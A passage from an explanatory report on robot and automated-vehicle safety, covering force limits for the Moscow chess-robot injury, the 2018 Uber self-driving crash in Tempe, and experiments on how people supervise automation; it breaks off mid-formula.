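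The method is poorly suited to chess. The opponent is sitting down, so the relevant speed is that of a reaching hand. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives this speed as 2.0 metres per second under the standard for positioning safeguards, which raises the distance in the example to 1.35 metres. A tournament board is only about half a metre across, so the arm could never move over it while the boy was in his chair. Even at 0.1 metres per second, the arm would need to stay 0.57 metres away from him, mostly because of the margins.

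Better tracking can reduce the distance needed between robot and person. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), methods that continuously measure a person's position and calculate everywhere the person could reach in time let a robot keep working about 0.2 metres away. The two buttons would be cheaper for a rented exhibition robot.

### Limiting the force of a blow

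Power and force limiting is based on the assumption that the robot will sometimes hit someone, so the engineer has to find the highest speed at which the force of the blow stays within what people can tolerate.

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive this speed from the energy of the contact. They treat the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring. The spring's stiffness k is the force needed to compress it by a given distance. When the robot hits a hand, the flesh compresses, the robot slows down and the hand speeds up. The compression and the force are greatest when the robot and the hand are moving at the same speed.

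Momentum is conserved, so that common speed is m_R·v/(m_R + m_H). Subtracting the energy of the two masses at that moment from the robot's original energy leaves ½μv², where

μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H)

is called the reduced mass. It is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. The missing energy is in the compressed flesh. A spring pressed with force F stores F²/2k, so

½μv² = F²/2k, and therefore v = F/√(μk).

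If F is the largest tolerable force, v is the highest permissible speed. The formula holds whether or not the robot bounces off, because the force peaks before then.

For hands and fingers, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives the specification's values as a force of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 0.6 kilograms. The limit of 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, applies to sustained contact, and it doubles to 280 newtons for a brief bump. Under the specification, the robot's mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of whatever it is carrying. Svarny and colleagues' arm weighed 23.9 kilograms, so it counts as about 12 kilograms with nothing in the gripper.

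The reduced mass is then 12 × 0.6/12.6, or 0.57 kilograms. With the stiffness converted to 75,000 newtons per metre, the highest speed for a bump is 280/√(0.57 × 75,000), or about 1.35 metres per second. An arm moving at 1 metre per second could hit an adult's free hand and stay within the limit.

The robot's weight hardly matters in this case, because a hand is light and the blow pushes it out of the way. An arm twice as heavy would have a limit of 1.34 metres per second. The chest has much more mass behind it, so it moves less easily. Svarny and colleagues calculated a limit of 0.50 metres per second for the same arm hitting one square centimetre of the chest.

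They also read the specification as forbidding any contact between a moving robot and the head, so their arm stopped when the operator's head came near. The 2025 standard requires a separate risk assessment for contact with the face and head. A child leaning over a chessboard puts his face roughly where the arm moves, so force limits alone wouldn't have been enough in Moscow, even with a gentle gripper.

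### Why a clamped finger is different

The boy's finger was caught between two jaws and couldn't move away, so the calculation for a bump does not apply to it. ISO calls a bump "transient contact", in which the body part can recoil. It calls clamping "quasi-static contact", in which the body part may be trapped between the robot and something else.

After a bump, the hand moves away and the force disappears within a fraction of a second, but a motor keeps pressing on a trapped finger for as long as it has power. People tolerate a short load better than a long one. According to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), the specification limits the force on a clamped hand to 280 newtons during the first half second after impact and 140 newtons from then on. In Moscow the grip lasted about 15 seconds, so the lower limit would have applied for nearly all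 of that time.

Limiting speed would also not protect a finger here. A gripper that closes very slowly carries almost no energy, but it can still crush a finger because its motor supplies more energy as it squeezes. Protecting the finger takes a cap on the motor's force, together with a rule that the gripper opens when it meets something unexpected. The rule alone would be weaker because it depends on the software recognising that something is wrong.

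Clamping also makes the arm's speed more dangerous. If the arm comes down on a hand lying on the table, the hand cannot recoil, and nearly all of the arm's energy goes into the flesh. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating a clamped body part as infinitely heavy, which makes the reduced mass equal to the robot's full 12 kilograms. To keep the force below 140 newtons, the arm could move at no more than 0.15 metres per second, a ninth of the speed for a free hand. They note that ISO/TS 15066 doesn't include this step. The specification changes the permitted force for a clamped hand but not the masses, which would allow 0.68 metres per second.

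The task in Moscow needed very little force. A chess piece of 50 grams weighs half a newton. If the gripper's fingertips have a coefficient of friction of 0.5, each has to press with only half a newton to hold it. Pressing with 5 newtons, ten times as much, would leave ample margin for jerky movements and still be less than a twenty-fifth of the sustained limit for an adult hand. If a motor or clutch had limited the grip to 5 newtons, the robot would very probably not have broken the boy's finger, even if every sensor had failed.

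### Adult volunteers, known tools and working sensors

The force limits come from tests on adults. Zanella and colleagues trace them to a project at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. The tests used only slow, sustained pressure. The higher limits for a bump are those results multiplied by at least two, a factor that other experiments support.

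Pain begins well before a bone breaks, so the limits have a safety margin for people like the volunteers. It is unclear how much of that margin remains for a seven-year-old, whose fingers are thinner and whose bones are still growing. If his hand tolerated half as much force as an adult's, the speed limit for a bump would also halve, other things being equal, and the limit on a sustained grip would drop to 70 newtons. The factor of one half is hypothetical, because a child's real tolerance cannot be worked out from the adult data.

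The adult values are also provisional. ISO wrote in 2016 that it expected them to change. Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, tested more than 100 people, using a pendulum for impacts and a pressing device for pinches, and calculated limits for both kinds of contact on all 29 body parts. The 2025 standard still kept the 2016 values.

The limits also depend on what touches the person. The same force hurts more when it acts on a smaller area. Zanella and colleagues explain that the force values typically assume a contact area of one square centimetre, but a tool with a sharp edge can touch a much smaller area. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) cites shoulder-muscle impact thresholds of about 168 newtons for a wedge and 272 for a cylinder. Its survey found no standard for the pinching and crushing hazards of multi-fingered robot hands.

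Roberta Nelson Shea, who works on technical compliance at the robot maker Universal Robots, asks in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* whether a weak, force-limited robot is acceptable if its job is to handle a knife. For this reason, the 2025 standard uses "collaborative" to describe a whole application, meaning the arm together with its tool, task and surroundings, and no longer a robot by itself. A chess robot with a force-limited arm and a strong gripper would still be dangerous.

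Separation monitoring depends on detecting people in time. A scanner that covers the floor around a chess table may detect the boy's legs but miss his hand. The standard walking speed is also too low for a running child. At 3 metres per second, the part of the distance that the table above allots to the person's movement would grow from 0.64 to 1.2 metres, so a robot that started braking at 1.19 metres could still be moving when the child reached it.

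ISO/TS 15066 requires a robot to make a protective stop if it detects a failure in its safety-related controls. The robot may restart only after a deliberate action by someone outside the shared workspace. This requirement doesn't help when a sensor works correctly but points at the wrong place.

### Whether the chess robot had to comply

ISO/TS 15066 did not apply to the robot in Moscow. It covers industrial robot systems and expressly excludes non-industrial robots, although it says its principles can be useful for them. It also exempts applications designed before its publication in February 2016. The chess robot had been in use for more than a decade by 2022, so it was probably exempt for that reason too.

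Mezha.Media describes the arm as an ordinary industrial one, and it may well have been. But ISO 10218 treats an arm as partly completed machinery until someone adds a tool and a program and installs it. Any tests the manufacturer had done would not have covered a chess gripper with a child's hand beside it.

The 2025 edition would not change the answer, because it excludes service robots that interact with the public and consumer products for the home, according to Hartmann and colleagues. An exhibitor who seats a seven-year-old opposite a robot arm therefore falls outside the standard, although a factory using the same arm to hand parts to a trained adult must measure the arm's contact forces to comply.

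Robophilosophy claims that the robot did not comply with current safety regulations. This is wrong if it refers to ISO's robot standards, which did not cover the robot. Russian law may have imposed other duties on the exhibitor or the organisers. The criticism of the design is still fair, because the methods for limiting a robot's force had been public for six years and anyone could have used them voluntarily. The organisers could have started by closing the gripper on a force gauge.

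## The Uber test car in Tempe and its safety operator

A force limit could have protected the boy in Moscow, but a car at city speed is too heavy and fast for one to work. It can keep pedestrians safe only by steering around them or stopping in time, so its software has to predict early where they are going. On 18 March 2018, shortly before 10 p.m., one of Uber's self-driving test cars failed to do this in Tempe, Arizona, and hit Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. She died at the scene, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car.

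The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors, computers and driving software. It could drive itself only on routes that Uber had mapped in advance, and that night it was on an 11.2-mile circuit through Tempe. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was a "human on the loop" who sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

### The last 5.6 seconds

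The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the approach from the car's records. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), with distances calculated from the recorded speeds. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second, and slowed slightly towards the end because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

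| Seconds before impact | Metres away | What the software took Herzberg for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 110 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 102 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 82 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 76 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 74 to 52 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 50 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
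| 2.5 | 48 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 28 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 22 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg on the right. By 1.2 seconds there was no longer room, and the software detected an emergency for the first time. It then held back its braking for one second. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, as the software began a plan to slow down gradually. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

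### Why the software could not predict her path

The software used an object's goal and tracking history to predict where it would go. The goal depended on the object's category, so a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. The tracking history was the list of places where the sensors had already detected the object.

The sensors tracked Herzberg throughout, and two positions a moment apart would have been enough to show that she was moving sideways across the road. But the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software stopped using an object's history whenever it changed the object's category. After each change, the software treated Herzberg as a new object with one known position and no direction of travel. If the new category was "unknown", the software also assigned her no goal, so it predicted that she would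 stay where she was. If the category was "vehicle" or "bicycle" and lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane she was in. Both predictions placed her outside the car's path until she was almost in front of it.

The software had a category for pedestrians but never classified her as one. Even the correct classification might not have been enough, because the software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from a person's measured speed and direction, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

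The car's driving system reported no sensor or system failures on the trip, so the problem was functional insufficiency of both kinds. The specification left out people who cross away from a crosswalk, and the system's performance was too limited to classify someone pushing a bicycle consistently. The car was within the operational design domain Uber had defined, which allowed this road, speeds up to 45 mph and driving at night.

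Uber knew that people jaywalk. Its operators practised on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and told investigators that they routinely met real jaywalkers during tests. Uber had therefore trained its operators for a situation that it had left out of the software. That can be a reasonable way to test a prototype, but only if the operator is reliable.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its category changes and to consider that a pedestrian might cross anywhere. It then replayed the sensor data from the crash. The new version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This was the company's own simulation of a case its engineers already knew, so it is weak evidence of how the software would treat other pedestrians. It does suggest that the sensors had collected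 enough information to save her.

### How late the car could have braked

Uber's software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity. The distance a car needs to stop is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate:

19.7² / (2 × 7) ≈ 28 metres

When the car first detected the pedestrian, it had about 110 metres to stop and needed about 28. It covered 28 metres in 1.4 seconds, so it could have started braking as late as 1.4 seconds before impact and still stopped in time.

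That calculation assumes full braking from the first instant. Uber also limited jerk, the rate at which braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate the car would have needed 1.4 seconds and 25 metres to reach full braking, then another 16 metres to stop. To stop within those 41 metres, it had to begin braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late by either calculation.

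The software then held back for one second, which Uber called action suppression. The software was still prone to false alarms, and Uber did not want the car to brake violently for hazards that weren't there. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the operator had a chance to take over. If the danger remained, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. If hard braking could only lessen the impact, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually instead.

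Together, these rules meant that the car would never brake hard for a hazard unless the hazard moved away or turned out to be false. A situation counted as an emergency only when stopping in time would take more braking than the limits allowed. One second later the car was about 20 metres closer, so the permitted braking was even less likely to be enough.

Removing the one-second pause would not have saved Herzberg by itself. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact with the same jerk limit, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed. With that limit and no pause, the car would have hit her at a little over 20 mph, which is much less dangerous.

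Limits on a machine's movement usually protect people by restricting how hard it can push or hit, but Uber's limits on braking put people at risk by restricting the car's ability to stop. A lower top speed would have been far more useful. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept to 25 mph and dropped action suppression. At that speed, with the new jerk limit and the same maximum braking, the car needs about 11 metres to stop and covers 13 metres in 1.2 seconds, so it would have stopped short of Herzberg even if it had recognised the danger just as late.

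### The brakes Uber switched off

The XC90 came from the factory with a system that warns the driver of a collision and then brakes by itself. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists and didn't depend on Uber's software, so it could have worked much like a runtime monitor. But it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons for this. Their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. The Volvo's brake controller also had no rule for which command took priority if both systems ordered braking. Fortune (2019) reported instead that the car's automatic braking was off to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", which sounds more like Uber's reason for action suppression.

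Volvo simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. These results may be too favourable, since Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly. The system was also designed to protect pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, about as fast as the car was going. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario with a real XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

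Uber solved both technical problems before it resumed testing, by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which braking command would take priority. Until then, its cars' autonomy was loosely constrained, and the person behind the wheel was the only check independent of the driving software.

### What the operator was doing

Uber required Vasquez to watch the road with her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake. A camera facing her showed that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down at the bottom of the centre console. During the first lap she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about one second before the crash.

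Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. She was not watching the road in any of the accounts given, but where she was looking is less certain because the camera could not see the bottom of the console. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed information about the driving system, but the tablet recorded no interaction then. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said she was reading Uber's staff messages on a work phone on her knee while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

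An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg in plain view under the streetlights, and the NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice her and respond. That estimate looks cautious, because maximum braking in tests at the site slowed the car at 0.92 g, which stops it from 44 mph in about 21 metres. A driver could therefore have started braking as late as 1.1 seconds before impact and still stopped in time. Vasquez looked up at almost exactly that moment, but she still had to understand what she was seeing and move her foot to the brake.

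The car gave her no alert when action suppression began. If it had, the alert would have come 1.2 seconds before impact, probably too late to prevent the crash. Earlier in the trip, when the system warned her that it was switching itself off, she took three seconds to take control, though she might have reacted faster in an emergency. Still, an alert that depends on the software recognising a hazard is of little use when the software recognises it so late. A camera that detects when the operator looks away can trigger an alert before the software recognises any hazard.

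The camera in Vasquez's car could not do this; it only recorded video for supervisors to review later. Uber told investigators that its spot checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. With so few checks, the real number was probably higher. Nobody had reported Vasquez, and in late 2017 Uber gave her an award for her performance.

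She was also alone in the car. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then installed the tablet, which made recording simple enough for the driver to do, and removed the second person. Uber said this let it put more test cars on the road. A second operator might also have missed Herzberg, because that person's main job was to record events, but few drivers would spend a third of a shift looking at a phone with a colleague beside them.

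### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency to watch a machine less carefully because it rarely goes wrong. The agency attributed all three failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people at the time but had no safety department.

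The remaining factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. A laboratory had found a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, although investigators could not tell whether she misjudged the car's speed or expected it to brake. On 1 March 2018, Arizona's governor had ordered developers testing a car with nobody inside to state in writing that it could reach a reasonably safe condition after a failure. The order required no such statement for a car with an operator inside, so the state was relying on the operator as much as Uber was.

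Complacency explains only part of Vasquez's behaviour. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, pointed out that she had already completed the route 73 times, and that much repetition would make anyone less watchful. But complacency usually means attention drifting during a long, uneventful watch. Vasquez's programme began playing before the car reached a public road, so her inattention looks more like a choice.

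### Who took the blame

The NTSB does not assign legal blame, so prosecutors took up that question. Polk (2019), the Yavapai County attorney, reviewed the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had worked with Uber. Her office found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (WAMC, *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car*, 2019), but it recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further. Uber had already reached a settlement with Herzberg's family.

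Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. That year, Uber announced the sale of its self-driving division for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). On 28 July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer said of the crash, "It was not a question of if but when", and argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

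*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Elish named the pattern after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of its nearest operator, whether or not anyone intended it. Elish first posted the paper in 2016, two years before the Tempe crash, so she did not base the idea on this case. An Observer column on the blog Memex later applied it to Uber's safety driver.

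Vasquez only partly fits the description of a moral crumple zone. She could take control by touching the brake or the wheel, and she would have had time to do so if she had been watching. Uber had trained her for at least three weeks, told her to watch the road and banned phones in the car. The prosecutor told the judge that she "had one job and one job only". An operator who had been watching and braked half a second too late would fit the description much better.

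*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. It classifies the car as Level 3, at which a driver may stop watching until the car signals the driver to take over. The NTSB thought Uber was aiming for Level 4. These levels describe how the finished product is meant to work, so they don't determine what Vasquez had to do during a test. Uber's test procedure required her to watch constantly, like the driver of a Level 2 car.

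Elish's idea is more convincing as a criticism of how the blame was divided. Uber, not Vasquez, decided to discard Herzberg's tracking history, suppress the braking, switch off Volvo's system and send operators out alone. It also knew that some operators were using their phones. If Vasquez had been ill that night, another distracted operator might have been in the same car on the same route. Her conviction was defensible, but it left her as the only person criminally punished for a crash that Uber had made much more likely.

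The conviction may deter other operators from watching television at work, but it can't do much to stop their attention from drifting. Uber's changes were better suited to that problem. When it resumed testing, it put two people in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime if the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. The camera also sends a report to a supervisor. Volvo's emergency braking stays on in case both people miss something.

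## Experiments on people who supervise automation

A camera can detect when an operator looks away, but an operator watching the road must still notice a failure, understand it and respond in time. Psychologists were studying how well people do this decades before Uber tested its cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) made the argument that much of the later research has tested. She wrote mainly about process industries, such as chemical production, where operators watch a largely automatic plant from a control room.

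Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify. The operator keeps the rest, which are often rare and difficult, and must also check that the machine is working. But operators used to learn how the plant worked by doing the routine tasks that the machine now does, so they are less prepared for difficult cases.

### What operators lose

Bainbridge writes that experienced operators can move a process to a new setting with few adjustments, and the output changes smoothly. Beginners overshoot and correct, so the output swings back and forth. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only monitored the plant for years may control it like a beginner. He also usually has to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling.

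Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. People who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes beforehand to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this.

Automation may hide a problem by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot used the rudder to compensate for a failing engine. The pilot did not know about the problem until the autopilot failed. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet towards the Pacific before the crew recovered it.

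Bainbridge's advice depends on how fast a process can fail. If the operator can safely leave it for several minutes while working out what is happening, a person can shut it down. If it can fail within a few seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. Where such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks nobody should build the process. A robot arm or a car can injure someone within seconds, so by this advice it needs protection that works without a supervisor.

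People still contribute things that designers can't specify. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, argues that engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, even though few of their solutions would work without it. For example, a nurse who sees a linen cart heading for a patient on the floor might shove a chair in its way without any procedure for doing so. Bainbridge would probably agree, since she ends by calling people impressive problem solvers when they have enough time.

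### Watching for a rare event

In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) trace the laboratory study of watchkeeping to Mackworth's experiments of 1948 and later, in which people became less likely to detect brief targets the longer they watched. Bainbridge concluded from such work that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

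The decline has at least two possible explanations, and they call for different remedies. The watcher may become worse at telling a target from the background, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity. Or the watcher may still see the difference but want stronger evidence before reporting it, which they call a shift in criterion. A dispatcher who no longer notices that a cart is drifting towards a wall may need a break or a clearer display. One who notices but waits to be sure may only need permission to press the stop button and risk a false alarm.

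Supervising automation adds another problem, because the machine is usually right. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this with 40 people in a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In four 30-minute sessions, the participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions. They also had to detect the malfunctions it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

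After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a system with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability changed. When participants had only the monitoring to do, they detected failures very efficiently and the pattern of reliability made no difference. People with other work to do seem to have stopped checking a system that behaved predictably, and the monitoring itself was probably not too hard.

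The experiment compared constant with changing reliability, so it doesn't show whether people check a better machine less. Bainbridge expected that they would, at least after a machine had worked acceptably for a long time.

A failure may make people wary again, but perhaps not for long. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a 2025 driving study, participants trusted the automation less after its first failure. Ten seconds after a second failure ended, their trust was already rising again. Trust is only a rough guide to how carefully someone watches, but if a robot fails only once a year, its failures are very unlikely to keep a supervisor alert.

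### Recovering after the automation fails

After noticing a failure, the supervisor may also have to do the machine's work. Kaber and Endsley studied how this depends on the level of automation. They divided a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and assigned each part to the person, the computer or both. This gave ten levels, from full manual control to full automation.

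Thirty university students then played a simulation in which coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for letting them reach the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate, so the students needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to work manually for one minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation and asked the students what was happening, to measure their situation awareness.

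The students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped to carry it out. They did worse when they and the computer generated strategies together, possibly because this overloaded them. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) also reports that people recover worse from automation failures when they have been removed from carrying out the task, so the kind of help that was most useful in normal operation also made recovery worse.

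An earlier experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people an expert system for navigation decisions and then made it fail. People who had relied on more automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide. Intermediate levels of automation kept people partly involved in the decisions and reduced this loss of understanding.

Later results varied, so Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and did worse when they had to take over. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, a 2025 study, calls this the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

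The meta-analysis measured these relationships with a rank correlation, which is +1 if more automation always goes with better performance and −1 if it always goes with worse. The average was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for manual work after a failure. Manual performance after a failure declined most when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for manual work after a failure.

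The last figure, −0.90, is a weak basis for a design rule, because the results of the individual experiments indicate that only two of the six measured performance after a failure. The boundary is still plausible, since someone who has to choose an action must first think about the situation. The analysis also found no safe middle level, as each added degree of automation seemed to bring some extra risk after a failure.

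One of the 18 experiments involved a robot. Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robotic arm with automation at different stages of the task. Of all the experiments, theirs showed the largest benefit in routine work and the largest loss of situation awareness.

### How long drivers take to resume control

At SAE Level 3, a car that needs help alerts the driver with a takeover request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across studies, with individual study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels 76 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 550 metres in 19.79. Takeover time depends strongly on the driver, the traffic, the form of the alert and what the driver was doing before it.

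Drivers may also take back control of a car before they can control it well. Schwarz, in a conference paper on vehicle safety, cites data suggesting that drivers of highly automated cars may need about 15 seconds to take back control and as long as 40 seconds to stabilize the car fully.

Recent experiments have tested how much warning drivers should get. For *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), researchers at Delft University of Technology put people in a driving simulator at 100 kilometres per hour. The participants did a memory task until they received a takeover request 7 seconds, or 194 metres, before they would reach a collision ahead. Afterwards they rated how much more or less time they would have liked, on a scale from 10 seconds less to 10 seconds more.

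The request in this experiment always came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation took over. That is long enough for someone to become absorbed in a memory task, but far too short to produce the boredom of a long drive. The experiment therefore measures recovery from an interruption better than it measures vigilance.

Many real interventions begin without any request, as the one in Tempe should have. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that drivers of Level 2 cars often step in unprompted, so researchers cannot measure their reaction time from an alert. The study instead measures the time between the driver's first action and the automation disengaging. It also notes that a faster takeover is not necessarily safer. A driver who brakes within a second but far too hard may be hit by the car behind.

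### When people step in to correct a robot

People who supervise robots seem to react mainly to a lack of progress. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices, intermediates and experienced operators supervised a robot as it explored an area. Novices waited for obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping. Experienced operators gave it more time and intervened when they saw it fail or navigate inefficiently. One intermediate participant let the robot sit against a wall for 10 to 20 seconds because it sometimes freed itself.

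*Q-OIL* (2026) reports a similar pattern for simulated robots that people correct during training. Eight participants, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, supervised about 2,000 recorded attempts across three tasks. The robots were making less progress just before a participant took over than at other times. Depending on the participant and task, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, judged by an estimate of where each action would lead.

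Waiting for a robot to stall before intervening is a poor way to prevent injuries, because a robot can be dangerous while its task is going well. Waiting is sensible when the worst outcome is a robot stuck against a wall. But the cart at Flat Rock was travelling to its shelf, and the chess robot in Moscow was completing its capture. A supervisor waiting for either machine to stall would have seen nothing wrong until it hit someone.

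### Approval, veto and emergency stop

The experiments make it possible to compare three common ways of supervising a robot, which differ in how much time the supervisor has and what the robot does if the supervisor does nothing.

| Design | Time available | If the person does nothing | What the person can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | As long as the person takes | The robot waits | A bad plan that the display reveals |
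| Timed veto | The length of the countdown | The robot acts | A bad plan that the person recognises in time |
| Monitoring with an emergency stop | From the first visible sign of danger until stopping is no longer possible | The robot continues | A bad movement, even one that no plan announced |

A porter who has approved 200 harmless moves by a robot may press the button for the next one without looking. This can undermine approval, which looks safest because an absent or distracted supervisor blocks the robot. Psychologists call it a commission error when someone follows an automatic recommendation without checking it against other evidence. Bainbridge noticed a similar problem in plants, where operators who had to keep a log to hold their attention could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

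Approving the cart's actions doesn't keep the porter practiced at steering it either. Kaber and Endsley class accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as out-of-the-loop work, because the person only reviews what the computer has chosen. The porter is a human in the loop by the definition used here, but he may be no better prepared to steer the cart than someone who watches it from the basement.

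A timed veto keeps the robot moving, but to stop an action the supervisor has to notice the announcement, understand it and object before the countdown ends. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) used countdowns of 4, 8 and 12 seconds with 37 people in a driving simulator. Automated driving ended when the countdown did, so the driver had to take over. A timed veto doesn't require the supervisor to respond, because the robot goes ahead if no one objects.

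More time helps a supervisor only if she is paying attention. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a dispatcher notices 90% of announcements of dangerous actions. If she can judge 60% of those within 4 seconds, she stops 54% of the dangerous actions and misses 46%. If a 12-second countdown lets her judge 95% of them, she misses about 15%. A longer countdown can't reduce her misses below 10%, because she doesn't notice the other 10% of announcements.

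An emergency stop is the only one of the three that can catch an error after the movement has started. The time available to press it depends on the robot's speed and on how early the danger becomes visible. If the dispatcher first sees the fallen patient when the cart is 3 metres away, and the cart moves at 1 metre per second and needs half a metre to brake, she has 2.5 seconds to press the stop. She has half a second to spare if she takes 2 seconds to notice and react, but none if she is reading an email. A stop also helps only where standing still is safe, which it was not for the boy whose finger was in the gripper.

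A robot can combine these designs. Approving the route before the trip and being able to stop the robot during it catch different errors, so it is worth having both, unless one person has to do both all day and gets tired.

### Why a more reliable robot can disappoint

A simple model shows how the robot and its supervisor interact. Call a failure dangerous if it will injure someone unless the supervisor stops it. The harm rate is then

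harm rate = failure rate × share of failures the supervisor misses

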